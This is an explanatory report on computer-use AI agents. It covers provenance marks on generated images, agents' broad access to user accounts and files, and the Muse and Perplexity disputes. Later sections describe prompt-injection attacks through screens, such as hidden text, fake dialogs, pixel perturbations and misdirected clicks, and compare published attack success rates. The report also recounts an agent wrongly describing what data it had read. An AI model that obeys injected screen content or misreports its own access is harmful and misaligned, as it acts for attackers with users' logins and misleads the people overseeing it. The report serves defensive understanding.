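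An agent can also reword a blocked request and retry with little effort. If each rewording had an independent 2.86% chance of success, 25 attempts would give about a 52% chance of at least one forbidden image. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one version will often block the next, so 52% is closer to an upper estimate for a typical blocked request than a forecast.

### Signed records and watermarks

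If a forged image gets through, the recipient may still be able to find out where it came from. There are now two ways to do this for images made with ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API.

Content Credentials are signed records attached to the image file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and can state which tool made the image, when, and what edits followed. A cryptographic signature ties the record to the file, and changing the record breaks the signature. However, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard lets some parts of the file change without detection. A valid signature shows who vouches for the record, but Young and colleagues stress that it does not make the picture true.

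SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is a watermark in an image's pixels. An encoder changes the image slightly, in a pattern people can't see, and a matching decoder looks for that pattern. The watermark carries much less information than a signed record, but it stays with the image when the file around it changes.

A screenshot copies only what the screen displays into a new file, so the new file lacks the original image's Content Credentials, the signed record attached to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that re-encoding and most uploads also strip this record. A computer-use agent can remove it without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by taking a screenshot to move a picture between programs.

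The watermark usually survives common changes to an image. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 such changes on 10,000 watermarked photographs, with the detector set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. When the changes were applied at random strengths, the detector found the watermark in 99.98% of cases for the version of SynthID offered to partners. The table compares the results at the strongest settings with those of WAM, the best rival watermark overall.

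| Change to the image | SynthID | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced quality, as in compression | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Geometric changes | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several changes combined | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| All 30 changes | 99.72% | 83.37% |

Recompression alone barely affects either watermark. A screenshot that someone crops, resizes and posts is closer to the combined changes, where the two differ by 42 points, so whether a watermark survives can depend on which one was used. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) reports that another watermark, TrustMark, was recoverable from 903 of 1,097 images (82%) after resizing.

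SynthID's developer reported its figures, which are based on photographs. Receipts and scanned forms are harder to watermark because they are mostly black text on white paper, and Young and colleagues note that no robust watermark yet exists for purely black-and-white images. OpenAI warns customers that JPEG conversion, cropping and screenshots can make its signals harder to detect. A deliberate attack is even more likely to defeat a watermark. Young and colleagues cite researchers who removed watermarks almost completely with little visible damage, and a forger can also choose a generator that never adds one.

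Even at the setting with a 0.1% error rate, an insurer that checked 100,000 genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 100.

Watermarks and signed records work better together. The watermark can hold an identifier for a stored copy of the signed record, so a checker can recover the record after a screenshot has removed it. Young and colleagues consider this the most promising route to a reliable answer. But a checker has to compare the two, because they can contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) signs 500 AI-watermarked images with a record that describes human editing. Software that reads only the signature would accept that record, even though the watermark still indicates that an AI model made the image.

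### Whether anyone reads the signals

Websites often ignore the marks that do arrive. In October 2025, Indicator, which covers online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five large platforms, which labeled about a third of them correctly. In a second round in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Incompatible formats are part of the problem. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, images from Meta AI carry a different kind of metadata, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognize.

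The tools companies offer for detecting images from their own generators have gaps too. When Indicator tested companies' public detectors in August 2026, only one recognized all the images from its own company's generator, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Another seven companies appeared to have no public detector.

If an image has no mark, the recipient can try a detector that looks for traces of AI generation in the pixels. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects results showing how fragile these detectors are. DRCT, one of the stronger ones, was right 89.6% of the time overall but 64.3% of the time on images that had been re-digitized, as happens when someone photographs a screen. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that most detectors also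 missed AI edits to real photographs. A fraudster might make this kind of edit to change the total on a genuine receipt.

An agent that processes invoices by looking at the screen is less able to detect a fake than any of these tools, because a screenshot doesn't include the signed record and the agent can't see the watermark. It would have to open the original file in a verification tool, and even if that tool finds nothing, the invoice may still be fake.

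## How much of a user's computer and accounts does the agent reach?

An agent that runs in its user's own account can usually reach almost everything the user can, because an operating system grants access to accounts and programs rather than to tasks. An agent asked to find one invoice can also reach the rest of the mailbox, the other files on the disk and every website where the browser is already logged in. The extent of this access depends on the product and its settings.

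### From the open window to the one-time code

A screenshot of the whole desktop contains every visible window and any notification on screen at that moment. Some products treat this as the lowest level of access. *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) describes the three profiles that OpenClaw offers on Windows. The lowest, Read-only, lets the agent see the screen and device information but not run commands, so the agent can still see a bank statement or private message that is open when it looks.

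With the mouse and keyboard, an agent can also reach things that weren't on the screen, such as by opening the mail program and reading messages from five years ago. Shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, usually give more direct control over files and networks than clicks do, though they are often easier to audit, as Chen, Liu and colleagues note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

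An agent with a command line can also read files without opening them in a window, so a user watching the screen may not notice. Some of those files give access to other systems. A developer's computer often holds SSH keys, which let their owner log in to other machines, and API tokens, which let programs use an online service in the owner's name.

An agent working in a user's browser doesn't need a password for websites where the user is already logged in. After a login, the site stores a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with each later request. The site then treats the request as the user's, whether the user or the agent clicked the link.

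Stored credentials extend the agent's reach to sites where the user is logged out. Meta says its Muse agent, launched in September 2026, can use a password from secure storage without seeing it. Gear Live (2026) adds that Muse pays with a one-time card number instead of the user's own. Such measures make it harder for the agent to leak a password or card number, but they don't limit what it can do after logging in to, for example, the user's bank account.

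Many people have their text messages copied to their computer, so an agent can read a one-time code in one window and type it into a login form in another. The code then no longer proves that whoever typed the password also holds the user's phone. An agent with the user's mailbox open could in principle also use a password-reset link, which many sites send by email, to enter an account the user never mentioned. A security key that the user has to touch is safer because the agent can't press it through the screen.

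### What one task needs and what it gets

Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for the power an agent has merely because it runs in the user's account and logged-in sessions, whether or not the task needs it. The opposite principle, least privilege, is that a program should hold only the access its task requires.

Shivam gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an invoice, check an email, compare the two with a spreadsheet and prepare a reply. The table lists the access this task needs and the access an agent in the user's account could have if nothing restricts it.

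| Layer | What the invoice task needs | What the agent can get |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | One email, one invoice, one spreadsheet | Every visible window and notification |
| Mouse and keyboard | Opening those items and writing a draft | Any control in any program |
| Files | Two files | Most files the user can open |
| Websites | The mailbox, if it is on the web | Every site with an active login |
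| Stored credentials | None, if the mailbox is open | Any password the browser will fill in |
| One-time codes | None | Codes that arrive by text or email |

The "needs" column is hard to fill in before a task starts. Nobody knows yet which folder holds the invoice, so the agent has to search folders that don't contain it. This is the best argument for broad access, and it applies to much of what people want an assistant for, but it mostly justifies read access. Searching doesn't require permission to delete files or send mail, and a search tool could return the three most likely documents without giving the agent access to the whole disk.

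Chen and colleagues trace many such failures to the moment when someone connects the agent to tools, sessions and permissions. For example, an agent can send the wrong attachment only if someone has already given it access to both the attachment and the send button, though the user sees the error as a mistake in judgment.

### What three macOS permissions opened

Apple's desktop system, macOS, doesn't let every program do everything the user can. In autumn 2026, Apple announced controls that will make users take more explicit steps to grant the broadest permission. Before those controls, a Mac user set most of an agent's reach with the three permissions below.

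| Permission | What it opened | What an agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Screen Recording | The contents of other programs' windows | Taking screenshots |
| Accessibility | Other programs' interface elements, and control over them | Reading the accessibility tree, clicking and typing |
| Full Disk Access | Files across the computer, including other programs' private data | Searching and reading without opening the program |

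Full Disk Access covers data from Mail, Messages and Safari, as well as backups and some administrative settings. A program can't grant itself this permission, so the user has to turn it on in System Settings. A narrower permission, Files & Folders, covers places such as Desktop, Documents and Downloads. But The Eclectic Light Company, a website about Macs, says people misunderstand the protected folders and so give programs Full Disk Access unnecessarily.

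Refusing Full Disk Access doesn't by itself keep mail private. An agent with the other two permissions can still open Mail and read messages on screen. Full Disk Access makes this faster and harder to notice, because the agent can go through years of messages in the background.

The permission can also apply to programs the user didn't have in mind. The guide to macos-messages, a tool for reading the Mac's Messages database, tells users who get an error to check that their terminal (the window where they type commands) has Full Disk Access. Because the user grants the permission to the terminal, a coding agent started from it can generally read the same files.

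Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* explains that Full Disk Access largely bypasses Apple's privacy controls because they would otherwise stop backup software from doing its job. A backup program needs to copy every file but not to understand any of them. It follows fixed rules and normally sends the copy to a place the user chose. An agent given the same permission can read a contract, work out who the other party is and write to them. Its next step depends on what it has just read, so a mistake or a malicious instruction in one file can affect everything else it can reach.

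Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that desktop agents such as OpenClaw and Muse often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access because it lets the agents do more kinds of tasks. Some people instead put the agent on a separate computer, which protects the files on their main machine but not the accounts they sign in to on the new one. Microsoft is developing separate Windows accounts for agents, which would start with limited permissions.

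### How much of the machine a task uses

In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) compared what an agent could use with what it did use. Their system quickly copies a live desktop for agents to work in, and the comparison was part of their case for restricting those copies.

Researchers recorded the files and system calls used when an agent called Agent S3 and a person did the same tasks from the first OSWorld benchmark. A system call is a request that a program makes to the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. The unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. Across tasks such as browsing and coding, the agent and the person used roughly a quarter of the calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

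A quarter of 400 system calls is still about 100, normally including those that open a file, write to it and send data over the network. Blocking the other 300 would close off some ways of attacking the operating system, but it wouldn't stop an agent from emailing the wrong document, which takes only ordinary calls.

The file count is more useful for assessing privacy, but it treats all files alike. Most of the 100,000 are presumably parts of programs and contain nothing personal, while a single SSH key can give access to a company's servers. The benchmark's machines also start in a prepared state, without years of someone's mail and photographs, so the unneeded files on a real computer would include far more private ones. Neither count measures access to online accounts, because a browser uses much the same system calls to load a weather forecast as to load a bank account.

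Recorded use is also only a rough guide to need. The agent may have opened files it didn't need, and a recording of a person's work can leave out things an agent requires. Huang and colleagues point out that agents run Python scripts and xdotool, a program that simulates mouse and keyboard input, which people don't use directly. They also exclude operating-system configuration and software installation, where access is irregular and may need special privileges. Their figures are therefore better evidence for narrowly limiting an agent's file access during browser and office work than when it maintains the computer.

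### Where the screenshots go

Unless the model runs on the user's machine, the agent has to send its observations to a server. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to go next, according to a court opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). An agent that sends one screenshot per round can send several hundred during a long job. If one company makes the agent and another supplies the model, both may hold copies of the screenshots.

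Running the model locally avoids sending the pictures to a model provider, but it doesn't narrow the agent's reach. Shivam stresses that the model and the tools are separate, so a model that runs entirely on the PC can still have tools that read, change or execute things there.

Providers set their own retention periods, which can vary with the product, the type of account and the user's settings. An agent that keeps only its three latest screenshots while it works removes older ones from the model's input, but this doesn't delete any copies on the provider's servers. An agent can also keep information from a screenshot after the screenshot itself is gone. Meta says Muse stores information it classes as important and uses it later to suggest further steps, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*.

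Privacy settings may not cover what users expect. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed class action filed on November 27, 2026. Two Californians allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of each page they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history, even when they weren't using the assistant. The court hasn't ruled on the claims, and no independent investigation has confirmed them.

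One technical remedy is to find personal data in a screenshot and cover it before the screenshot leaves the computer. Researchers have begun to build tests for this kind of exposure. Chen and colleagues list one, WebPII, alongside benchmarks for prompt injection and harmful actions, but they consider it still unclear how to translate results from such tests into controls at a particular point in a deployed system.

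A detector that finds each personal detail 98% of the time would still miss some on many screens. If each screen shows 20 details and the detector finds each one independently of the others, it would cover all 20 on only 67% of screens. Over a job with thirty screenshots, it would miss about 12 of 600 details. The detector also has to leave some details visible. An agent answering the invoice email needs the supplier's name and the amount due, which are the kinds of details a privacy filter is designed to detect.

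Many of those details belong to other people. An inbox contains messages from people who never installed an agent, and the online store owner's order list contains customers' addresses. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the privacy company Proton had raised this objection to ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages, which requires Full Disk Access. Proton warned that the plugin can read messages from people who never use ChatGPT but write to someone who does. Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?* raises the same issue for lawyers and their clients.

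OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request requires it, and that it processes and stores their content locally by default. This limits how much OpenAI collects, but it doesn't give the other person in the conversation any say, and they may be unable to tell that an agent read their messages.

### The dispute over Muse and Apple Messages

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc., installed it on his iPhone and on a Mac mini that he used for testing agents. On September 19, Muse sent him an article idea based on a private Messages conversation with his podcast cohost about the new iPhone. It also mentioned an editor's message about a Monday deadline.

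Aten asked Muse how it knew. It replied that it had read notifications as they arrived on the Mac and had no access to his chat history. He didn't believe notification previews could explain so much detail. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, he then found signs that Muse was syncing the Mac's Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He said he had never granted Full Disk Access and that Muse didn't appear in the macOS list of programs that had it.

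Meta replied on September 30 that this wasn't possible. Its spokesman Andy Stone said Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and Muse's separate Messages connector. Another executive, David Singleton, said even a bug in the app couldn't bypass these protections, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. Meta said that if Aten's messages had synced, he must have opted in. Singleton conceded that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

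After that concession, neither side believes the notification story, and they mainly disagree about whether Aten gave permission. He may have granted it and forgotten, the setup screens may have misled him, or there may have been a real bug. Aten took the row number to mean that Muse had copied thousands of items, but it may not show how many messages were copied, and Centrum.cz lists a misreading of what had synced as a possible explanation. Nobody has reported an independent examination of the Mac or a repeat of the incident that would settle the question.

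Whether Aten or Meta is right, Aten couldn't find out what the agent had read by asking it. A language model generates its account of its own access like any other text, so the account can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. The macOS permission list is better evidence, but Aten and Meta disagree about what it would have shown. Using a separate computer didn't keep Aten's conversations away from the agent, because they were on that computer too.

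### When the website objects

A user can let an agent into an online account, but the company running the website may object. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon said Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon couldn't tell the agent's visits from a person's.

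The main claim rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against hacking, which prohibits access to a protected computer without authorization. A 2016 ruling in a case between Facebook and Power Ventures supported Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website can revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied that holding to AI agents.

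On March 9, 2026, a district judge temporarily barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from customers' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered the accounts with users' permission but without Amazon's, and had sent private account information to Perplexity's servers, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

On appeal, Perplexity and Amazon disagreed about who was accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in the user's address, and said its own computers never entered Amazon's systems. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers directed the assistant, so the assistant's actions were Perplexity's, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. One judge suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, Stockopedia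 reported.

The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on August 4 and lifted the ban. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the court reasoned that the user "accesses" Amazon, because the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back directions. The judges added that a broader reading of a criminal law could expose ordinary users to prosecution. The digital-rights group EFF had urged the court to rule this way. Amazon requested a rehearing, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court denied the request on September 10.

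The decision concerned a temporary ban, and the judges limited it to the facts before them, including that the browser ran on the user's own computer. It therefore doesn't establish that users may send agents anywhere. If an agent's browser runs in the provider's data center, the provider's machines contact the website, so the Power Ventures ruling may fit better. Muse works from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta may not be able to rely on Perplexity's win.

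Amazon has since shifted toward contract law and technical blocking. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta has said that the agent can't see passwords, but both claims could be true if Meta's systems store passwords that the model never reads.

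Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge narrowed that lawsuit on December 1 but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. No court has made a final ruling on whether Perplexity is liable.

For now, a user's consent does much to protect the maker of a locally run agent from a federal hacking claim in the western states. It doesn't require a website to admit the agent or release the user from the site's terms. Amazon tells people who send Muse shopping that the agent's access violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

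## Can something shown on the screen take over the agent?

A prompt injection on the screen can take over an agent, which then acts for the attacker with its user's logins and files. Early in 2026, a single attempt against a leading model working through a graphical screen succeeded about one time in six. The lowest rate since then is below one in a thousand, but it was measured against one particular attacker. On a similar test of coding agents, a stronger attacker brought a low success rate back up to 91%.

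### Why a model confuses content with instructions

Most software keeps commands and data apart. When an online store looks up a customer's name, a programmer has already fixed the command, and a well-built database treats whatever the customer typed as text to search for, even if it looks like a command. A vision-language model has no such barrier, because it computes each action from the user's instruction and the screen together. Developers mark which part came from the user and train the model to give that part more weight, but this learned tendency can fail on an input unlike those in training.

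A screenshot makes it harder for the model to tell who wrote what. The store's button labels, the owner's notes and a stranger's review all reach the model in one picture, and the picture's data doesn't record who wrote which words. The model has to infer this from the layout, which anyone who can post text or images partly controls.

An agent has to follow some on-screen instructions to complete tasks like those in OSWorld 2.0, so ignoring all of them would be safe but useless. For each instruction, it has to judge whether its user would want it followed. Office workers make the same judgment about an email that appears to come from their boss, and they sometimes get it wrong.

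An injection can also outlast the page it came from. If it leads the model to write in its notes that the next step is to upload a file, that note can stay in the history after the software has discarded the screenshot. In later rounds, the attacker's instruction looks like part of the agent's own plan.

An attacker can compromise many agents without choosing a particular victim. In Anthropic's example, one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it. A browser agent is an especially useful target because it can open web addresses, fill in forms and download files, as Anthropic notes in a post on its defenses.

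### What an attacker can put on the screen

The simplest method is to put an instruction in visible text that the agent will read, such as a product description or a chat message. A person would usually notice something odd, but a user who has handed over a task may not be watching. An agent that reads the DOM can also read text that the page never displays, which even a watchful user wouldn't see.

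A deceptive interface element imitates something the agent expects to operate, such as a dialog box or a download button. Its position and appearance suggest what to click, so it needs no text addressed to the agent. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes pop-up attacks from 2024 that worked this way. Those attacks needed inside knowledge of the interface to achieve high success rates, and the tests measured only whether the agent clicked, not what happened next.

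An attacker can also alter an image's pixels so that the model produces an action the attacker chose, even if the image contains no readable instruction. *VPI-Bench* cites one such method, WebInject, which changes how a web page is rendered and steers a single step. These changes are harder for a person to notice than text. They are also more fragile, since shrinking a screenshot can disrupt a pattern that depends on exact pixel values, unless the attacker has accounted for the resizing.

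### When the agent decides correctly but clicks on the wrong thing

Most prompt injections work by changing what the agent decides to do. For example, a store owner asks the agent to copy a review, but the review contains an instruction and the agent follows it instead. Someone who reads the agent's stated plan may notice, because the plan no longer matches the request.

An attacker can instead misdirect the agent's click without changing its decision. For example, the agent clicks what looks like an advertisement's close button and records that it closed the advertisement, but the click activates something else. This can happen when the button is a lookalike or when a window opens between the agent's screenshot and its click.

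Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority. An agent becomes a visual confused deputy when the user has given it permission to click but an attacker controls what the click does. UI-TARS-desktop's own status window blocked its click on a send button, which shows that a click can be diverted even by accident.

Training a model to refuse malicious instructions doesn't help much when an attack misdirects its clicks without showing it an instruction. A useful check would compare the control the agent described with the control under the pointer at the moment of the click. Published test results also provide little evidence about this risk. Anthropic defines robustness as how often an attacker can get the model to follow an injected instruction, so a low rate doesn't show that the model's clicks are hard to misdirect.

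### VPI-Bench attacks the computer through the web

*VPI-Bench* tests visual prompt injection in 306 cases on copies of five platforms. Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News have about 79 cases each, email has 46 and Messenger has 23. In each case, an imaginary user gives the agent a harmless task, such as buying the cheapest pair of glasses. The attacker's content then arrives through a channel the platform would normally allow, either pop-up advertisements on the shopping, travel and news sites or messages in email and Messenger.

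The test covers both web and desktop, and in 71.6% of cases the attack needs something outside the browser, such as a local file or the command line. The researchers plant mock files, including one with bank details, and observe whether the agent reads or sends them. More than half the cases aim both to take private information and to perform an unauthorized action. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or how the agent works, and leaves malicious content where agents are likely to come across it.

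Cao and colleagues report how often each agent starts the malicious task (the attempted rate) and how often it finishes (the success rate). An agent that often starts but rarely finishes may be failing because it lacks skill, so it could become more dangerous as its general abilities improve. Three language models read the record of each run and decide by majority vote whether the agent started or finished the task. This lets the test cover varied attacks, but the verdicts are less certain than those of a script that checks whether a file has left the machine.

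The researchers tested eight agents. On some platforms, attacks deceived computer-use agents up to 51% of the time and browser agents up to 100% of the time. These are the worst results, not averages, and on Messenger one case changes the rate by more than four percentage points. The two groups also use different models and software, so the difference between their rates doesn't show that wider access makes an agent safer.

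Whether the injection appeared early or late in the task made little difference. Warnings in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) were largely ineffective, while special training and the companies' protective layers helped somewhat. Agents were more likely to adopt a malicious task that resembled the user's own. This helps attackers, since someone who controls a shop page can safely guess that the visitor is shopping.

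These agents are from 2025, so the rates are out of date. The effect of an instruction's resemblance to the task seems more likely to last, because any model has more difficulty distinguishing an instruction that fits the task from a legitimate one.

### Anthropic's results on graphical screens

System cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with each major model, provide the longest public record of attack success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the rates depended heavily on what the agent was operating. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed, while 17.8% of single attempts on a graphical interface succeeded. By the 200th attempt on the graphical interface, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

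In the later cards, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks based on how models respond. It is allowed 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The table gives results for models using extended thinking, meaning they write out reasoning before they act.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
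|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 42.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The rate did not fall steadily from one release to the next. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of another Anthropic card, lists 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview, lower than Opus 4.8's rate. Models with different strengths were released in between, and the attacker may have changed too.

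The differences at the bottom of the table are too small to rank the models. Fable 5.1's 0.07% is two successes in 2,800 attempts. When Anthropic retested Opus 5 for the Fable 5.1 card, it recorded five successes, compared with about 15 in July.

The Fable 5.1 card also corrects an error by Gray Swan, which had labeled some runs "without thinking" when the models were thinking. For Opus 5 on graphical screens, the rate without thinking was 3.57%, not the 0.39% in Anthropic's July card. A developer who switched thinking off to save money would have relied on a rate about nine times too low.

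Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic says it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

### Why 200 attempts don't break every scenario

If every attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

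1 − (1 − 0.178)^10 ≈ 86%.

If all scenarios were equally easy to break, the attack success rate after 200 attempts would be practically 100%. The reported rate is 78.6%, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others.

The lower figure is the share of all attempts that succeed, while the higher one appears to be the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The higher figure, 78.6%, matches 11 of the 14 scenarios, so the attacker probably succeeded at least once in 11 and failed all 200 times in each of the other three. If so, about 23% of attempts in those 11 scenarios succeeded.

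Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern on an older Gray Swan test. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after ten attempts, fairly close to the actual result, but 99% after a hundred. By the hundredth attempt, the attacker had used up most of the easy cases and was mainly retrying hard ones.

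An average attack success rate can make an agent look safer than it is in a particular situation. In July, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. Roughly 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. An attacker who knows which scenario is weak would concentrate on it, and the agent's user has no easy way of knowing whether the task at hand resembles it.

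### Zero successes in the browser, with safeguards on

Anthropic uses its own test for browsers, in which the agent encounters attacks in screenshots or page text. A program checks whether each injection achieved its goal. The attacker gets ten attempts per scenario, far fewer than with Shade. The results below are for models running in Claude Cowork with thinking on.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
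|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Cowork always runs at least part of auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, so the middle columns describe the model alone rather than the product customers use.

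A more capable model is not automatically harder to hijack. Sonnet 5 was hijacked about 30 times less often than the larger Mythos 5. Thinking does not consistently help either. It made Opus 4.8 harder to hijack when coding but easier to hijack in the browser, where the hijacking rate without thinking was 17.8%.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI and Google had published much less by the middle of 2026. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents after Opus 4.8 came out in late May. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score from one injection test, which used known attacks on connectors (the links between a model and outside services). Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Neither company showed how an attacker's chances of success grew with repeated attempts.

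Gray Swan's own benchmark allows some comparison of models. It replays attacks that people submitted in public competitions and that worked on several models. In the July results, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. On a later version of the benchmark, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest rival.

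Anthropic published these figures and chose which models to compare, but Gray Swan ran the later test, and the UK and US governments' AI institutes helped create the benchmark. Claude ran without its special injection defenses, while rivals ran as customers get them, which if anything favors the rivals. But attacks often work best on the models they were written against, so a model that was a target in the competition tends to score worse. Anthropic's later card leaves out such models for this reason. The gap is large enough that Claude's lead is probably real, at least against this kind of attack.

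Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable on graphical screens, where the attacker succeeded in 4.1% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and none when the model called tools directly. Cheaper models are also improving. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the gains in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

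### Training the model and screening what it reads

Developers can train a model to resist injections by placing hostile instructions in practice tasks and rewarding it for finishing the user's job without following them. The tasks also need to include legitimate on-screen instructions. Training has to reward both safety and finishing the task, because a model rewarded only for safety could learn to ignore everything it reads, and one rewarded only for finishing could learn to obey whatever looks helpful. Even with both rewards, telling hostile instructions from legitimate ones remains difficult, because attackers will try to make theirs look legitimate.

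Anthropic adds two screening layers around the model. Probes inspect incoming content before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier inspects the action the model is about to take and can block it. Auto mode uses both, so a successful attack has to get past the probes and the classifier.

In the browser test, auto mode reduced about 406 successful attempts against Opus 4.8 to one. If the two layers were equally good and failed independently, each could miss about one attack in twenty and together they would still produce this result. They may not be fully independent, since an instruction that closely resembles the user's task could get past both.

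Safeguards can improve quickly. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic found that the original safeguards lowered the attack rate for Opus 4.5 only slightly, from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

Probes alone have been less effective on graphical screens than in coding. In the July tests with thinking on, they cut the attack rate on Opus 4.8 by 70% in coding but by 28% on graphical screens, to 5.11%. For Fable 5.1, they made no difference on graphical screens. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, but a likely reason is that a probe can detect a suspicious passage more easily in a file's text than in a crowded screenshot.

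Screening also interrupts legitimate work. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless screen in a thousand, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 26% of 300-step tasks. Making the filter more sensitive will catch more attacks, but it will also block more harmless screens, such as an expense claim that contains the words "please forward this to".

One safeguard can also weaken another. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as possibly involving hacking or dangerous biology, an older model answers instead. In the browser test without injection safeguards, this happened in about 16% of attempts, which produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Opus 4.8 answered in roughly 121 attempts, and the attack succeeded in 20 of them, or about 17%. When Fable 5.1 answered by itself, the rate was under 1%. The attacks that triggered the filters may have been unusual, so the change of model may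 not explain the whole difference. Still, a user who pays for the more robust model can get the weaker one when the agent encounters suspicious content.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

A fixed set of attacks only measures how well a model handles those attacks. Real attackers can see what fails and write something new, and Anthropic warns that static tests can give a false sense of security. In a mild example from Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% once Gray Swan had added newer attacks and scenarios, though the second test also let older models answer some requests.

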